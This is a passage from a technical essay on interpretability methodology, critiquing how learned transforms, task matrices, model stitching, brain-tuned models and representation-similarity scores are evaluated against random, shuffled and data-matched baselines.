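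They also trained a "brain-tuned" version to predict the recordings better, and it beat the permuted control in all six combinations. The control doesn't quite fit this comparison, because it differs from the brain-tuned version in more than the order of the images. It was also trained with a reversed gradient and a slightly different loss function. The natural control would be ordinary tuning on permuted images.

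Against the original models, the brain-tuned version had a significant overall advantage in four of the six combinations. This supports a benefit, but less uniformly than six out of six would. The difference suggests that adversarial training on permuted images itself did some harm, at least in some settings, making the brain-tuned models look better by comparison.

### Brain targets built from text

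A target can also be substituted unintentionally, when a "brain" target is built partly from something other than brain data. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, from 12 people listening to stories. The aim was to find axes of brain activity, learn a linear map from a language model's activations to those axes, and then steer the model's output by adding an axis's direction to its activations. This is steering rather than probing, but the attribution claim has the same form.

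The raw MEG signal for a single word is very noisy, so Andric fitted a regression that predicts brain activity from text features (a word's frequency, its part of speech and the change in a GPT model's embedding). Andric averaged the predictions for each word and used them as the brain data, then extracted 20 axes with independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals.

The clearest result concerned an axis related to word frequency. Steering TinyLlama, a small language model, along it shifted the frequency of the words that the model produced, with an effect size of 0.92 standard deviations. The controls were these:

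- A random direction of the same length had no effect (−0.02).
- A direction from a probe trained on word frequency shifted the output the wrong way (−0.30) and made the text less fluent.
- The difference between the average activations for common and rare words, a standard way to build a steering direction, had a larger effect (1.67) with no significant change in fluency.
- With outputs matched for fluency, the brain axis still shifted the scores of the learned map.

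Andric argues from the probe comparison that passing through brain data filters out something that a direct text probe misses. But the larger effect of the simple difference suggests that the probe was just a poor way to find a steering direction. The random direction is also a weak baseline, since it is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any direction that affects word frequency.

Andric also tested for circularity by rebuilding the axes without some of the text features. Leaving out the GPT feature changed little, and the old and new versions of the main axes correlated at 0.82 to 0.95. Leaving out word frequency reduced the correlation for the frequency axis to 0.19, so Andric describes that axis as supervised rather than as emerging from the brain data.

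The most direct test would be to scramble the MEG recordings before fitting the regression, but the published controls don't include it. The regression makes each word's "brain data" a linear mixture of text features, and the recordings determine only the mixing weights. ICA is designed to undo linear mixing, so if the mixture retains all the features, ICA should recover roughly the same components whatever the weights are, including weights fitted to scrambled recordings. A frequency axis might then appear, and steer the model just as well, without any usable brain signal.

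## Differences in training data

When a transform trained on correct targets beats one trained on shuffled targets, it may have done so because it learned the task from those targets. In the film review example, suppose a researcher trains T on 10,000 labelled reviews to output a single number, high for praise and low for complaint. A new probe on T(h) only has to learn where to put the cut-off, and ten labelled reviews may be enough for that. A probe on h with the same ten reviews has to estimate thousands of weights and will do badly, so T gives a large gain, which comes from the 10,000 reviews used to train it.

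This doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the extra information is in the weights of T. That information is about how h relates to labels in general, which is what a probe trained on few examples most needs.

### Five routes for extra data

Extra data can enter a comparison in at least five ways:

- **Task labels.** The transform's training used labels for the probe's own task, or labels that nearly determine them, such as star ratings for a sentiment probe.
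- **Unlabelled inputs from the task's domain.** Film reviews without labels still reveal which directions of h vary among film reviews, and a transform can rescale h accordingly.
- **A teacher model's training data.** A transform that learns to imitate another model picks up some of what that model learned from its own data. Imitating Llama 2 on a few hours of stories draws indirectly on trillions of words of text.
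- **Unequal data between encoders.** One encoder's training set was larger than the other's, or closer to the task.
- **Overlap with the test set.** Some test examples, or near copies of them, were in the transform's training data.

Even a small overlap can inflate the score. If a probe would score 70% on new examples, and the transform has memorised the labels of a tenth of the test set, the probe will score 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73%. Removing exact duplicates often isn't enough, since neighbouring seconds of a recording or two photographs of the same object are nearly the same example. It's safer to set aside whole speakers, patients or documents before training anything. This may be impossible with a teacher model, because few developers publish a full list of their training data.

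Random and shuffled controls were designed for other purposes and mostly miss these differences.

| Route | Random transform | Shuffled targets | A comparison that matches the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels | Uses none | Attaches them to the wrong inputs | Give the labels to the baseline probe |
| Unlabelled inputs | Uses none | Uses them all | Fit whitening or principal components on the same inputs |
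| Teacher's training data | Uses none | Breaks the link to it | Train the baseline probe on the teacher's predictions |
| Unequal encoder data | Leaves it unequal | Leaves it unequal | Train both encoders on the same data |
| Test-set overlap | Has none | Keeps the inputs, scrambles the labels | Remove the overlap and retrain |

Training on any data can help a learned transform beat a random one. Shuffling the labels gives a more selective control because it keeps the inputs. If a transform benefited only from unlabelled film reviews, the shuffled version might benefit too, and the control would reveal this. But labels are informative only when paired with the right inputs, so shuffling removes the benefit of 10,000 labelled examples along with anything human-like or brain-like in the target. The real transform then outperforms the shuffled one, but the result doesn't show which of the two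 mattered.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a probe trained on h with 1,000 labelled reviews scores 70. A researcher fits a transform on 10,000 other labelled reviews, then trains a new probe on its output with the original 1,000. The new probe scores 79, so she reports a gain of 9 points. For a data-matched baseline, she then trains a probe on h with all 11,000 labelled reviews. It scores 78, which reduces the gain to 1 point.

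| | Probe trained on 1,000 labels | Probe trained on 11,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No transform | 70 | 78 |
| Transform fitted on the further 10,000 | 79 | 80 |

All the numbers are invented. The matched comparison is the diagonal one, between 78 and 79, because both conditions use the same 11,000 labels in total. With 2,000 test reviews, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the remaining 1-point gain could easily be chance.

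The bottom right cell uses the 10,000 reviews twice, first to fit the transform and then to train the probe. It also uses 11,000 labels in total, so 80 against 78 is a matched comparison too. However, a transform may separate the reviews it was fitted on more cleanly than new ones, and a probe trained on those same reviews will rely too much on that separation. The score could even fall below 79 as a result. One remedy is to fit the transform on part of the data and train the probe on the rest.

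The extra labels raise the probe's score by 8 points without the transform but by only 1 point with it, because the transform already supplies most of the information in them. Since the two contributions overlap, the share attributed to each depends on which is added first, and the 9-point gain should not be split into 8 points from the labels and 1 from the transform. The table does show that the labels used to train the transform are enough to explain most of the gain.

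Matching the baseline's training data to the transform's is harder when the transform's data aren't labels for the task. For example, an ordinary probe can't train on odd-one-out judgments or brain recordings. If the data are unlabelled inputs, the baseline probe can label them and retrain on its most confident predictions. If they are human judgments or brain recordings, the closest control is to replace them with another target for the same inputs that contains about as much information.

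### Task matrices

*Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer* (O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia, 2025) reported that a linear map called a task matrix beat linear probes by up to 80%. The map seems to have had extra data, since it is fitted to a model that has already learned the task.

The method starts with an encoder and a copy of it fine-tuned on a labelled dataset, together with the copy's output head V, which turns its final representation into a score for each class. Let h be the original encoder's representation at some layer and h′ the fine-tuned copy's final representation of the same input. The team chose the matrix W that minimises

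Σᵢ ‖Whᵢ − h′ᵢ‖²

over the training set. For a new input, they computed Wh and passed it to the head V. The baseline was a linear probe on the original encoder's final layer.

| Component | Inputs | Learns to predict | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy and its head V | Training set | Task labels | The text or image itself |
| Map W | Training set | The copy's final representation | Whichever encoder layer scores best |
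| Baseline probe | Training set | Task labels | The encoder's final layer only |

All three components used the same training set, so the map's advantage didn't come from having more labelled examples. In a further experiment, the team cut the data for all three to 20%, which kept the quantities equal.

In the claim that 1% of the training data is enough to build a task matrix, the 1% refers to the inputs used to fit W. Unless the copy was also fine-tuned on the same 1%, W approximates a model that learned from all the labels, and the matched baseline would be a probe trained on all the labels.

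Whether the map followed by the head can do more than a linear probe depends on the head. The paper writes V as a single matrix, so the class scores VWh are a linear function of h. The algebra goes a step further. Let the rows of H be the vectors hᵢ and the rows of H′ the vectors h′ᵢ. The least-squares solution is W = H′ᵀH(HᵀH)⁻¹, and therefore

VW = (H′Vᵀ)ᵀH(HᵀH)⁻¹.

The rows of H′Vᵀ are the class scores that the fine-tuned copy gives to the training examples (apart from any constant in the head). So VW is exactly what one would get by fitting a linear probe to those scores by least squares. A task matrix with a linear head is a linear probe that learned from a teacher's scores instead of from labels. (RoBERTa's classification head in the widely used Hugging Face library includes a hidden layer with a tanh function. With that head, the combination would be nonlinear, and this equivalence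 would fail.)

If the head is linear, the advantage can come only from the layer, the teacher's scores, or the way the two classifiers were fitted. The table gives accuracy for RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer text encoder.

| Dataset | Probe, all data | Task matrix, all data | Probe, 20% | Task matrix, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6 (question types) | 79.8 | 84.9 | 30.3 | 55.0 |
| ATIS (flight enquiries) | 89.3 | 95.5 | 42.7 | 77.7 |
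| Banking77 (customer requests) | 64.3 | 83.2 | 14.1 | 46.5 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 71.2 | 76.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 |

The 80% is a relative improvement on TREC-6 and ATIS with 20% of the data, equal to 25 points on TREC-6 and 35 on ATIS. By the same measure, the improvement on Banking77 was 230%, mostly because the probe did so poorly.

The choice of layer probably explains a good deal of the gap between the map and the probe. With all the data, the map's best layers for ATIS and Banking77 were among the first seven, while the probe had to use the last. The team used the last layer's first token, which isn't trained to summarise a sentence in RoBERTa's original training. The paper describes no separate validation set for choosing the layer, so the map may have been scored on the test set 24 times and the probe only once. For CLIP with 20% of the data, four of the best task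 matrices used the final layer, as the probe did. Three of them beat the probe by 1.3 to 1.5 points, and the fourth scored 11.9 points lower.

The team may also have trained the probes badly. The probe's accuracy fell by 12 points when the team cut SNLI to a fifth of its size. That fifth still has more than 100,000 sentence pairs, and a linear probe for three classes on RoBERTa-large has only about 3,000 weights, so the rest of the data should hardly have helped. Too few training steps would explain the drop better than too few labels, and would not affect the map, whose least-squares solution doesn't depend on the number of steps. The 42.7% accuracy on ATIS also looks suspicious. About 70% of the queries in the standard ATIS test set are ordinary flight requests, so a probe that always answered "flight" would do better, unless the team rebalanced the data.

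Results on other encoders fit this reading. On all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a much smaller model built to summarise sentences, the ordinary probe scored 90.9% on Banking77, compared with 88.3% for the task matrix and 89.0% for the fine-tuned copy. The task matrix still won on four of the seven text datasets. On DINOv3, a recent image encoder, O'Brien and colleagues found that probes generally did better. *Task Matrices*, an earlier version of the work, claimed more modest results, with near fine-tuned accuracy on some datasets and marginal improvements on others.

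In one ablation, the team removed the map and applied the fine-tuned head directly to RoBERTa's representations, and accuracy on Banking77 dropped to 1.7%. This shows that the head does not work without the map, but not that the map outperforms a probe on the same layer. In a second ablation, they fine-tuned CLIP with a head frozen at random weights and found that task matrices still worked. They take this to mean that the technique needs no fine-tuned components. Although the head was not learned, W still approximates representations that were fine-tuned on the labels.

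Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training least-squares probes on every layer, once on the labels and once on the copy's scores. Until someone does, the results are evidence that RoBERTa's earlier layers contain a lot of linearly readable information about these tasks, but only weak evidence that mapping to a fine-tuned model is a better way to read it.

### Matching the data behind two encoders

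Researchers faced a similar problem in 2018, when translation and language modelling were two popular ways to pretrain text encoders. The best-known encoders from the two methods were trained on different data, so a better probe score could reflect either the training task or the data.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs, then the standard networks for text, on language modeling and translation with the same news text. They also tried autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence) and skip-thought (predicting the neighbouring sentences). They then trained classifiers with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech and its CCG supertag, a more detailed label for its grammatical role, with 1,327 possible values.

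When both models were trained on 5 million sentences, the language model scored 96.6% on part-of-speech tagging and the translation model scored 96.0%, a gap of 0.6 points. The gap on supertags was 0.4 points. The same translation model trailed a language model trained on 63 million sentences by 0.9 points on both tasks. Language modelling therefore kept its lead when the amount of data was equal, but the lead was smaller. A language model trained on only 1 million sentences also did better on both tasks than the translation model trained on 5 million.

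The translation models also learned from a German version of every sentence, so training on equal numbers of sentences doesn't make the data identical. The result can also depend on how many sentences are used. The best skip-thought model scored 90.8% on parts of speech after 1 million sentences, below an untrained LSTM's 93.8%. After 63 million sentences, it scored 95.6%.

The comparison with untrained LSTMs depended heavily on how many labeled examples the classifier was trained on. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when it uses the first layer of an untrained LSTM and the first layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The "usual tag" method gives each word the tag it had most often in the classifier's training set.

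| Labels used | Untrained, parts of speech | Language model | Usual tag | Untrained, supertags | Language model | Usual tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8 | 96.7 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.0 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With all the labels, training the encoder seems to improve part-of-speech tagging by about 3 points. With 1% of the labels, the gain is 20 points, and the untrained network does worse than guessing each word's most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a classifier with plenty of labels can memorise which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. In support, they found that untrained networks preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than any trained network did. A random-encoder control therefore needs to be run at several label counts, since the count can determine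 whether pretraining looks nearly worthless or essential.

### Brain alignment and the language of the training data

The same issue affects claims about which encoders resemble the brain. In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how well language models' activations predicted functional MRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They expressed each score as a fraction of the best score that the noise in the data allows.

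| Model | Main training language | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | English (about 90%) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese (about 55%) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

LLaMA-2 resembles English speakers' brains more closely than Chinese speakers', while Baichuan2, which has the same architecture and size, shows the reverse. A study using only LLaMA-2 might have concluded that language models in general resemble English speakers' brains more closely. Each language's recordings came from a different laboratory, which would seriously confound a comparison of languages within one model. But both models were tested on the same recordings, so a better scanner at the English site can't explain why LLaMA-2 does better than Baichuan2 on English and worse on Chinese. The reversal is good evidence that something about the models' training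 matters, most likely the language of the data, although their tokenisers, which split text into pieces, also differ.

The title overstates the results. After accounting for the share of training data, alignment still fell as the grammar of the listeners' language became more distant from English. The partial correlation had a magnitude of 0.34, compared with 0.47 for training share. The paper reports both correlations as negative, but a negative correlation for training share would mean that more data in a language makes alignment worse, so that sign is presumably a mistake. Neither figure is precise with only three languages, and Guo and colleagues call for at least ten.

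The study suggests a confound to check for in work on learned transforms, although it involves no transform itself. If someone fine-tunes LLaMA-2 on brain recordings of Chinese listeners hearing stories and a Chinese grammar probe improves, the cause may be the additional Chinese text, since the model had seen little Chinese before. Fine-tuning on the stories alone, as in the brain-tuning experiments with audio, would test that explanation.

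### When the label identifies the dataset

Training sets of the same size can still differ in composition. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-14B, a language model, to identify three types of reasoning (*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, 2026). The 250 questions for each type came from a single dataset: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate.

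The probe could have reached 100% accuracy by recognising the dataset. To test this, the team used ridge regression to predict the activations from the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the predictions from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is close to chance for three classes. They conclude that the separation between classes came entirely from format.

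The fall to chance doesn't support this conclusion, because it would have happened even if the activations represented deduction perfectly. Each dataset corresponds to exactly one reasoning type. Regressing activations on the dataset's identity subtracts each dataset's average, so all three classes end up with the same average, or very nearly the same with ridge regression. When balanced classes have equal averages, the best weights for a logistic probe are zero. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and leave to future work a version that removes only the option count and response length.

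Their other checks are also inconclusive. On the two datasets with four answer options, the probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, which looks like an error. Two options always mean abduction and the other two types are equally common, so the classifier should score about 67%.

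The study establishes that the original 100% isn't evidence of separate reasoning types, because the design can't distinguish reasoning types from datasets. No regression can fix this afterwards. Separating the two requires either several datasets for each type, so that the probe can be trained on some and tested on the others, or questions of different types in the same format.

A transform can make this problem worse. If its training data included unlabelled questions from all three datasets, it may have learned to stretch the directions that distinguish the datasets, which would improve a probe for "reasoning type" when labels are scarce. Giving the baseline the same questions would equalize the training data and might remove the gain, but neither probe's score would then be strong evidence about reasoning.

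### Isn't extra data the point of a transform?

One could object that people fit transforms to reuse data from elsewhere, so it seems odd to compare against a data-matched baseline, which removes that advantage.

As a point about usefulness, this is right. A researcher with 1,000 labels who can download the transform from the invented example gets 79 instead of 70. If the other 10,000 reviews are private, the 78 from the matched baseline isn't available to her, and she should use the transform. Task matrices have a similar practical motive, since O'Brien and colleagues propose them for cases where storing or releasing a fine-tuned model is impractical. (If the head is linear, releasing VW would be simpler still. For a six-class task on RoBERTa-large it has about 6,000 weights, against more than a million in W.)

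Showing that a transform is useful isn't enough to support a claim about why it works. If the researcher says that her transform works because it is brain-like, she is predicting that a transform without brain-like structure wouldn't work as well. The data-matched baseline tests whether extra labels alone would improve the probe as much, and in the example they nearly do. Someone who believed the claim might spend heavily on brain scans when a few thousand more labelled reviews would have been cheaper and about as good.

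The objection is stronger when the data themselves are the claimed cause of the improvement. If the claim is that human similarity judgments help few-shot learning, the baseline can fairly leave them out, and a baseline that includes them tests only how best to use them. The baseline still needs everything else that came with the judgments, such as the images and any information about the probe's classes that a non-human source could have supplied equally well.

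## Transforms fitted between two models

The task matrices in the previous section link a model to a fine-tuned copy of itself. Researchers also fit maps between models trained separately, sometimes on different kinds of data. Such a map may work because of what fitting added, so its success doesn't by itself show that the two models share content, though researchers often conclude that it does.

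Two designs are common. Here A and B stand for models, not matrices. In stitching, an input passes through A's early layers, then a learned map, then B's later layers, and the researcher measures how well this hybrid performs B's task. Both models stay frozen, and the map is usually linear with an added constant, T(a) = Ma + c, where a is A's representation. In probe transfer, the researcher trains a probe on A's representations, maps B's representations into A's space, and applies the probe there without retraining it.

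### Two ways to fit the map

Direct matching fits the map to B's activations. It chooses M and c to minimise

Σᵢ ‖Maᵢ + c − bᵢ‖²,

where bᵢ is B's own representation of input i at the layer that the map feeds. Task-loss matching instead runs the whole hybrid and adjusts M and c until the final answers are right. Nothing in that objective requires T(a) to resemble b.

Suppose that B tells cats from dogs, and that some linear score s(a) is close to 0 when A sees a cat and close to 1 when it sees a dog. Take B's representation of one cat, b₀, and of one dog, b₁. The map

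T(a) = b₀ + s(a)(b₁ − b₀)

then sends every cat to somewhere near b₀ and every dog to somewhere near b₁, and B's later layers classify both correctly. The map has used nothing from B except two points. All the real work happens in s, which is a linear probe on A. Task-loss matching can find a solution like this one, so it makes the map part of the probe. A high score shows that A's representation contains usable information about the label, but not that B represents cats in a similar way.

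### Early stitching results

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, used a fitted transform to connect the early layers of one image network (A) to the later layers of another (B). The two networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights. When the transform was fitted to minimize task loss, the stitched networks often performed about as well as B alone. Fitting it to match B's activations directly gave worse results and failed badly at several layers.

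In a more surprising experiment, A had trained on ImageNet and B on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels for features such as facial attributes. The paper calls B "randomly initialized", which apparently means that its CelebA training started from random weights, not that it was untrained. The hybrid's accuracy, as a percentage of B's, fell by only 3% even at the last layer tested. But always guessing the more common answer scores 80.5%, which is 87.63% of B's accuracy, so the last two columns below give the share of B's advantage over guessing that each hybrid kept.

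| Layer | Direct matching | Task loss | Advantage kept, direct | Advantage kept, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a (early) | 97.72% | 99.77% | 82% | 98% |
| 4d | 93.45% | 98.42% | 47% | 87% |
| 5b (last) | 95.57% | 97.02% | 64% | 76% |

The 3% loss is therefore about a quarter of B's improvement over guessing. The last row is also weak evidence about B. In the standard version of this architecture, only an averaging step and a linear output layer follow 5b. The map, the average and the output layer are all linear, so the hybrid is a linear probe on ImageNet features. With about a thousand channels and 40 labels, the map can produce practically any such probe, and an output layer with random weights would probably have performed just as well.

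Direct matching has the same problem at the last layer. A least-squares map followed by a linear output layer is a least-squares probe trained on B's scores, by the same algebra as for task matrices. Direct matching is a more demanding test when nonlinear layers follow the map, because those layers may produce poor outputs from activations that differ from B's.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and used task-loss matching to stitch layers at different depths across all 256 ordered pairs of networks. A late layer of A could be stitched into almost any earlier layer of B with high accuracy, but stitching from an early layer to a much later one worked poorly. They had expected each layer of A to fit one or two nearby layers of B.

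The cat-and-dog example suggests why. A's late layers make the class easy to read, so a map can pass on the class and little else. A's early layers don't make it easy to read, and the few remaining layers of B can't make up for that. This is only a plausible account, because the stitches in this study applied one small map at every position in the image, which is more restrictive than the example. Hernandez's team considered a similar explanation, along with the possibility that the stitches were "hacking" B with unrealistic activations. They compared the stitched activations with B's real ones, but the differences were smaller and less consistent than they had expected, so they couldn't confirm it. Stitches trained to match B's activations never reached high accuracy, even after 30 passes through the data, compared with four for the task-loss stitches.

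The team also repeated the stitching with one network left untrained, and accuracy was mostly low. This random-encoder control rules out the stitch solving the task by itself. It can't rule out a map that passes on only the class, because such a map also needs a trained A to supply the class and a trained B to turn it into an answer. The control gave the expected result even though the experiment's scores didn't measure similarity.

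### Matching a layer to itself

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested stitching on a case with a known answer. Within one network, the layer most similar to any given layer should be that layer itself. Between two networks with the same architecture, it should usually be the layer in the same position. They trained ten ResNet-18 convolutional networks and ten small ViT-Ti vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then counted how often each similarity measure, including linear CKA for comparison, picked the right layer. Linear CKA needs no fitted map. It compares how similar examples are to each other in one representation with how similar they are in the other.

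| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

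Task-loss stitching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. The test counts a near-tie as a failure, so some of these errors may reflect tiny differences between hybrids that all performed well. Even so, a measure on which most layers tie is of little use for finding shared content. Direct matching did better, but for transformers its accuracy score was barely better than choosing between networks at random.

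Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is close to the hacking hypothesis. They trained detectors to tell B's ordinary activations from unusual ones, and the detectors could usually distinguish B's real activations from those produced by task-loss maps, often perfectly. Every map started from the direct-matching solution, so training on the labels moved it away from that solution. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the starting map changed nothing and was already perfect. They still consider a low score after task-loss matching informative, because if even a map trained on the labels can't make A's representation work in B, the two are probably not interchangeable.

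### Models that rely on different cues

Direct matching can also rate two models as similar when they separate the same classes using different cues. Smith and colleagues (2025) showed that task-loss stitching has this problem with visual cues, and Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found it with direct matching too. They trained A on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class, and B on the ordinary images. A did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images. Yet when they fitted and tested the map on images with the pixel, direct matching rated the deep layers of A and B as highly similar.

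This makes sense if each model's deep layers group images mainly by class. A linear map can then line up A's ten groups with B's ten groups, even though A's classification is based on a pixel and B's on the objects. The models only need to share the class labels. One could check this with little compute by subtracting each class's average from both representations and testing whether the map still predicts B's activations within a class.

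As a different check, Athanasiadis and colleagues start from random noise for each training image x and adjust it into an input x′ that A represents almost exactly as it represents x. This input usually differs from x in everything that A is insensitive to. They then fit the map on these new inputs, with B's response to x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If B is insensitive to the same things as A, its response to x′ resembles its response to x, and the map still works. If B responds to features that A does not, the map learns the wrong targets and fails.

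With this version, the similarity between the pixel model and the ordinary one fell to chance in the deep layers. Similarity to the ordinary model fell less for a model with a different random start and for one with self-supervised training. The team also fitted maps on the new inputs with the original class labels as targets, and the results were much like those of standard stitching. So the new inputs still contained the information A needed, and similarity fell because of how B responded to them.

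In another experiment, neither A nor B had seen the coloured pixels in training, but the data for fitting the map included them. With every objective the team tried, standard stitching learned to use the pixels, so a map can succeed through a cue that neither model had learned to use. The team measured this reliance on the pixels by moving each class's pixel pattern to another class in the test images and recording how far the hybrid's agreement with B fell. The new method greatly reduced this drop, often to nearly zero.

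The new test may be too strict for some purposes, because the generated inputs start as noise and B may respond erratically to them even if it treats natural images much as A does. The published results cover only image classifiers, and the team acknowledges that there is no independent measure of true functional similarity to check them against.

### Linear maps from images to text

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, connected image encoders to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. A linear map turned the encoder's output into a series of vectors, which GPT-J received in place of word embeddings. They trained the map on captioned photographs, using the captioning loss, and kept both models frozen. They compared encoders trained with different amounts of language. The caption score below, CIDEr-D, is higher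 when a caption shares informative words with human captions. The last column shows how often the caption of an animal photograph named the right animal.

| Image encoder | Its training | Vectors given to GPT-J | Caption score (COCO) | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFRN50, random weights | None | 2 | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| BEIT, random weights | None | 196 | 5.2 | – |
| BEIT | Images only | 196 | 22.3 | 13% |
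| NFRN50 | Images with class labels | 2 | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT, fine-tuned | Images, then class labels | 196 | 51.0 | – |
| CLIP | Images with written descriptions | 144 | 54.9 | 59% |

The results with random encoders show that GPT-J and a trained map can't produce good captions by themselves. On questions about images, though, even a random encoder improved accuracy. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 20.6% of questions correctly with no image, 25.3% with a random encoder and 33.3% with CLIP, so more than a third of CLIP's advantage over no image doesn't require a trained encoder. A random network may preserve some information about the image, or the trained map's vectors may improve GPT-J's answers whatever the image shows.

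The scores rise with language supervision, but the encoders also differ in architecture, training data and the number of vectors they supply, which the team didn't control for. The two trained versions of BEIT are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in fine-tuning, which more than doubled the caption score. Class labels in training are just numbers, so BEIT received no text, but people chose the classes because they had names for them. Fine-tuning probably made those categories easier for a linear map to read. Consistent with this, linear probes on the original BEIT generally found less fine-grained information than probes on NFRN50 or CLIP.

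Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and image models organise concepts in structurally similar ways. The success of a linear map is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a linear map can send linearly independent vectors to any targets. CLIP's vectors have 3,072 dimensions. If its average vectors for 1,000 kinds of object are linearly independent, a linear map can send each one to an input that makes GPT-J write the right word, even if the two models arrange those objects in unrelated ways, and training on captions would reward a map that did this.

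When GPT-J named the wrong animal using the original BEIT's representations, that animal was about as closely related to the right one as in the mistakes made with CLIP. This suggests that the map conveys some degrees of similarity as well as separate categories. A stronger test would train the map without any captions about animals and then have GPT-J caption images of animals. A map based on shared structure should still get fairly close, whereas a lookup table would have no entries for them.

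### Similarity scores and chance

One can also compare two representations without fitting a map, so that no labels enter the comparison, but chance can still inflate the score. Take n examples and two sets of independent random vectors with d dimensions each. From the formula for linear CKA, the expected score is roughly

d / (n + d).

With eight times as many dimensions as examples, the score is 0.89, even though the two sets have nothing in common. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers the score, but it still tends to rise with the width of the model. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of A with every layer of B and report the best match, and deeper models provide more chances for a high score.

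Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both with a shuffled control. They keep A's representations in order, shuffle which of B's representations belongs to which example, and recompute the score many times. If s is the real score and τ the value that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

Calibration can reverse a ranking. A raw score of 0.60 with τ = 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.30 with τ = 0.10 becomes 0.22. When a study reports the best match over all layers, the calibration applies each shuffle to all of B's layers at once and repeats the search for the best match. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the best still inflates the result.

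Gröger's team applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even across images and text. Using 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of models, they measured the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with linear CKA. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when they instead measured whether two models agree on each example's ten nearest neighbours, a measure whose chance level here is only about 1%, whatever the models' width. The team concludes that models converge on which examples are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. Because the CKA correlation is still 0.45, "much weaker" describes the global trend better than their "largely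 disappears".

The calibration rules out width and layer search as explanations, but not simple content that both models represent. Shuffling breaks every link between an image and its text, so two models could beat the shuffled scores just by both distinguishing people from buildings. The result also does not mean that linear maps between models must fail, because CKA treats two representations as identical only if they match after rotation and uniform rescaling, whereas a fitted map can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

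### Transferring a probe

In probe transfer, the map runs from model B's space to model A's. Because the map and A's probe are both linear, the transferred probe is a linear probe on B. It can't do better than the best linear probe on B, so if it beats one trained directly on B, the direct probe had too few labels or poor training. Transfer is interesting because the probe's weights came from A.

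How much the results of transferring a probe from A to B depend on A varies with the texts used to fit the map. If the map is fitted by least squares, the algebra for task matrices applies again, so transferring the probe is the same as scoring those texts with A's probe and training a least-squares probe on B to predict the scores.

Suppose the probe detects sentiment. If the map is trained on film reviews, A's probe in effect labels the reviews, and B's probe learns from those labels. Success then shows that sentiment is linearly readable in B, which an ordinary probe would also have shown. If the map is trained on encyclopedia articles, the transferred probe is built without any of B's representations of reviews. It can work on reviews only if a relation between the two models that holds for articles also holds for reviews. Success is then much better evidence of shared structure, and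 A's probe cannot have labeled B's task data. But articles also contain praise and criticism, so the map may still have learned from sentiment, and both models may be tracking something simpler, such as particular words.

The number of texts also matters. A map between two 2,048-dimensional spaces has about 4.2 million weights, or 2,048 for each output. With only 128 texts, each output has just 128 values to fit, so the map can normally fit any targets perfectly, including shuffled ones. A perfect fit on those texts is therefore not evidence that the two models' representations are related. The map may still work on new texts if the activations vary mainly along a few dozen directions, so the number of weights doesn't discredit a result on held-out data, but it does make the following comparisons more important.

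| Comparison | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| The same map fitted on mismatched texts | Any map of this form, fitted to activations like these, would do |
| Random directions in A, sent through the real map | Most directions separate the classes anyway |
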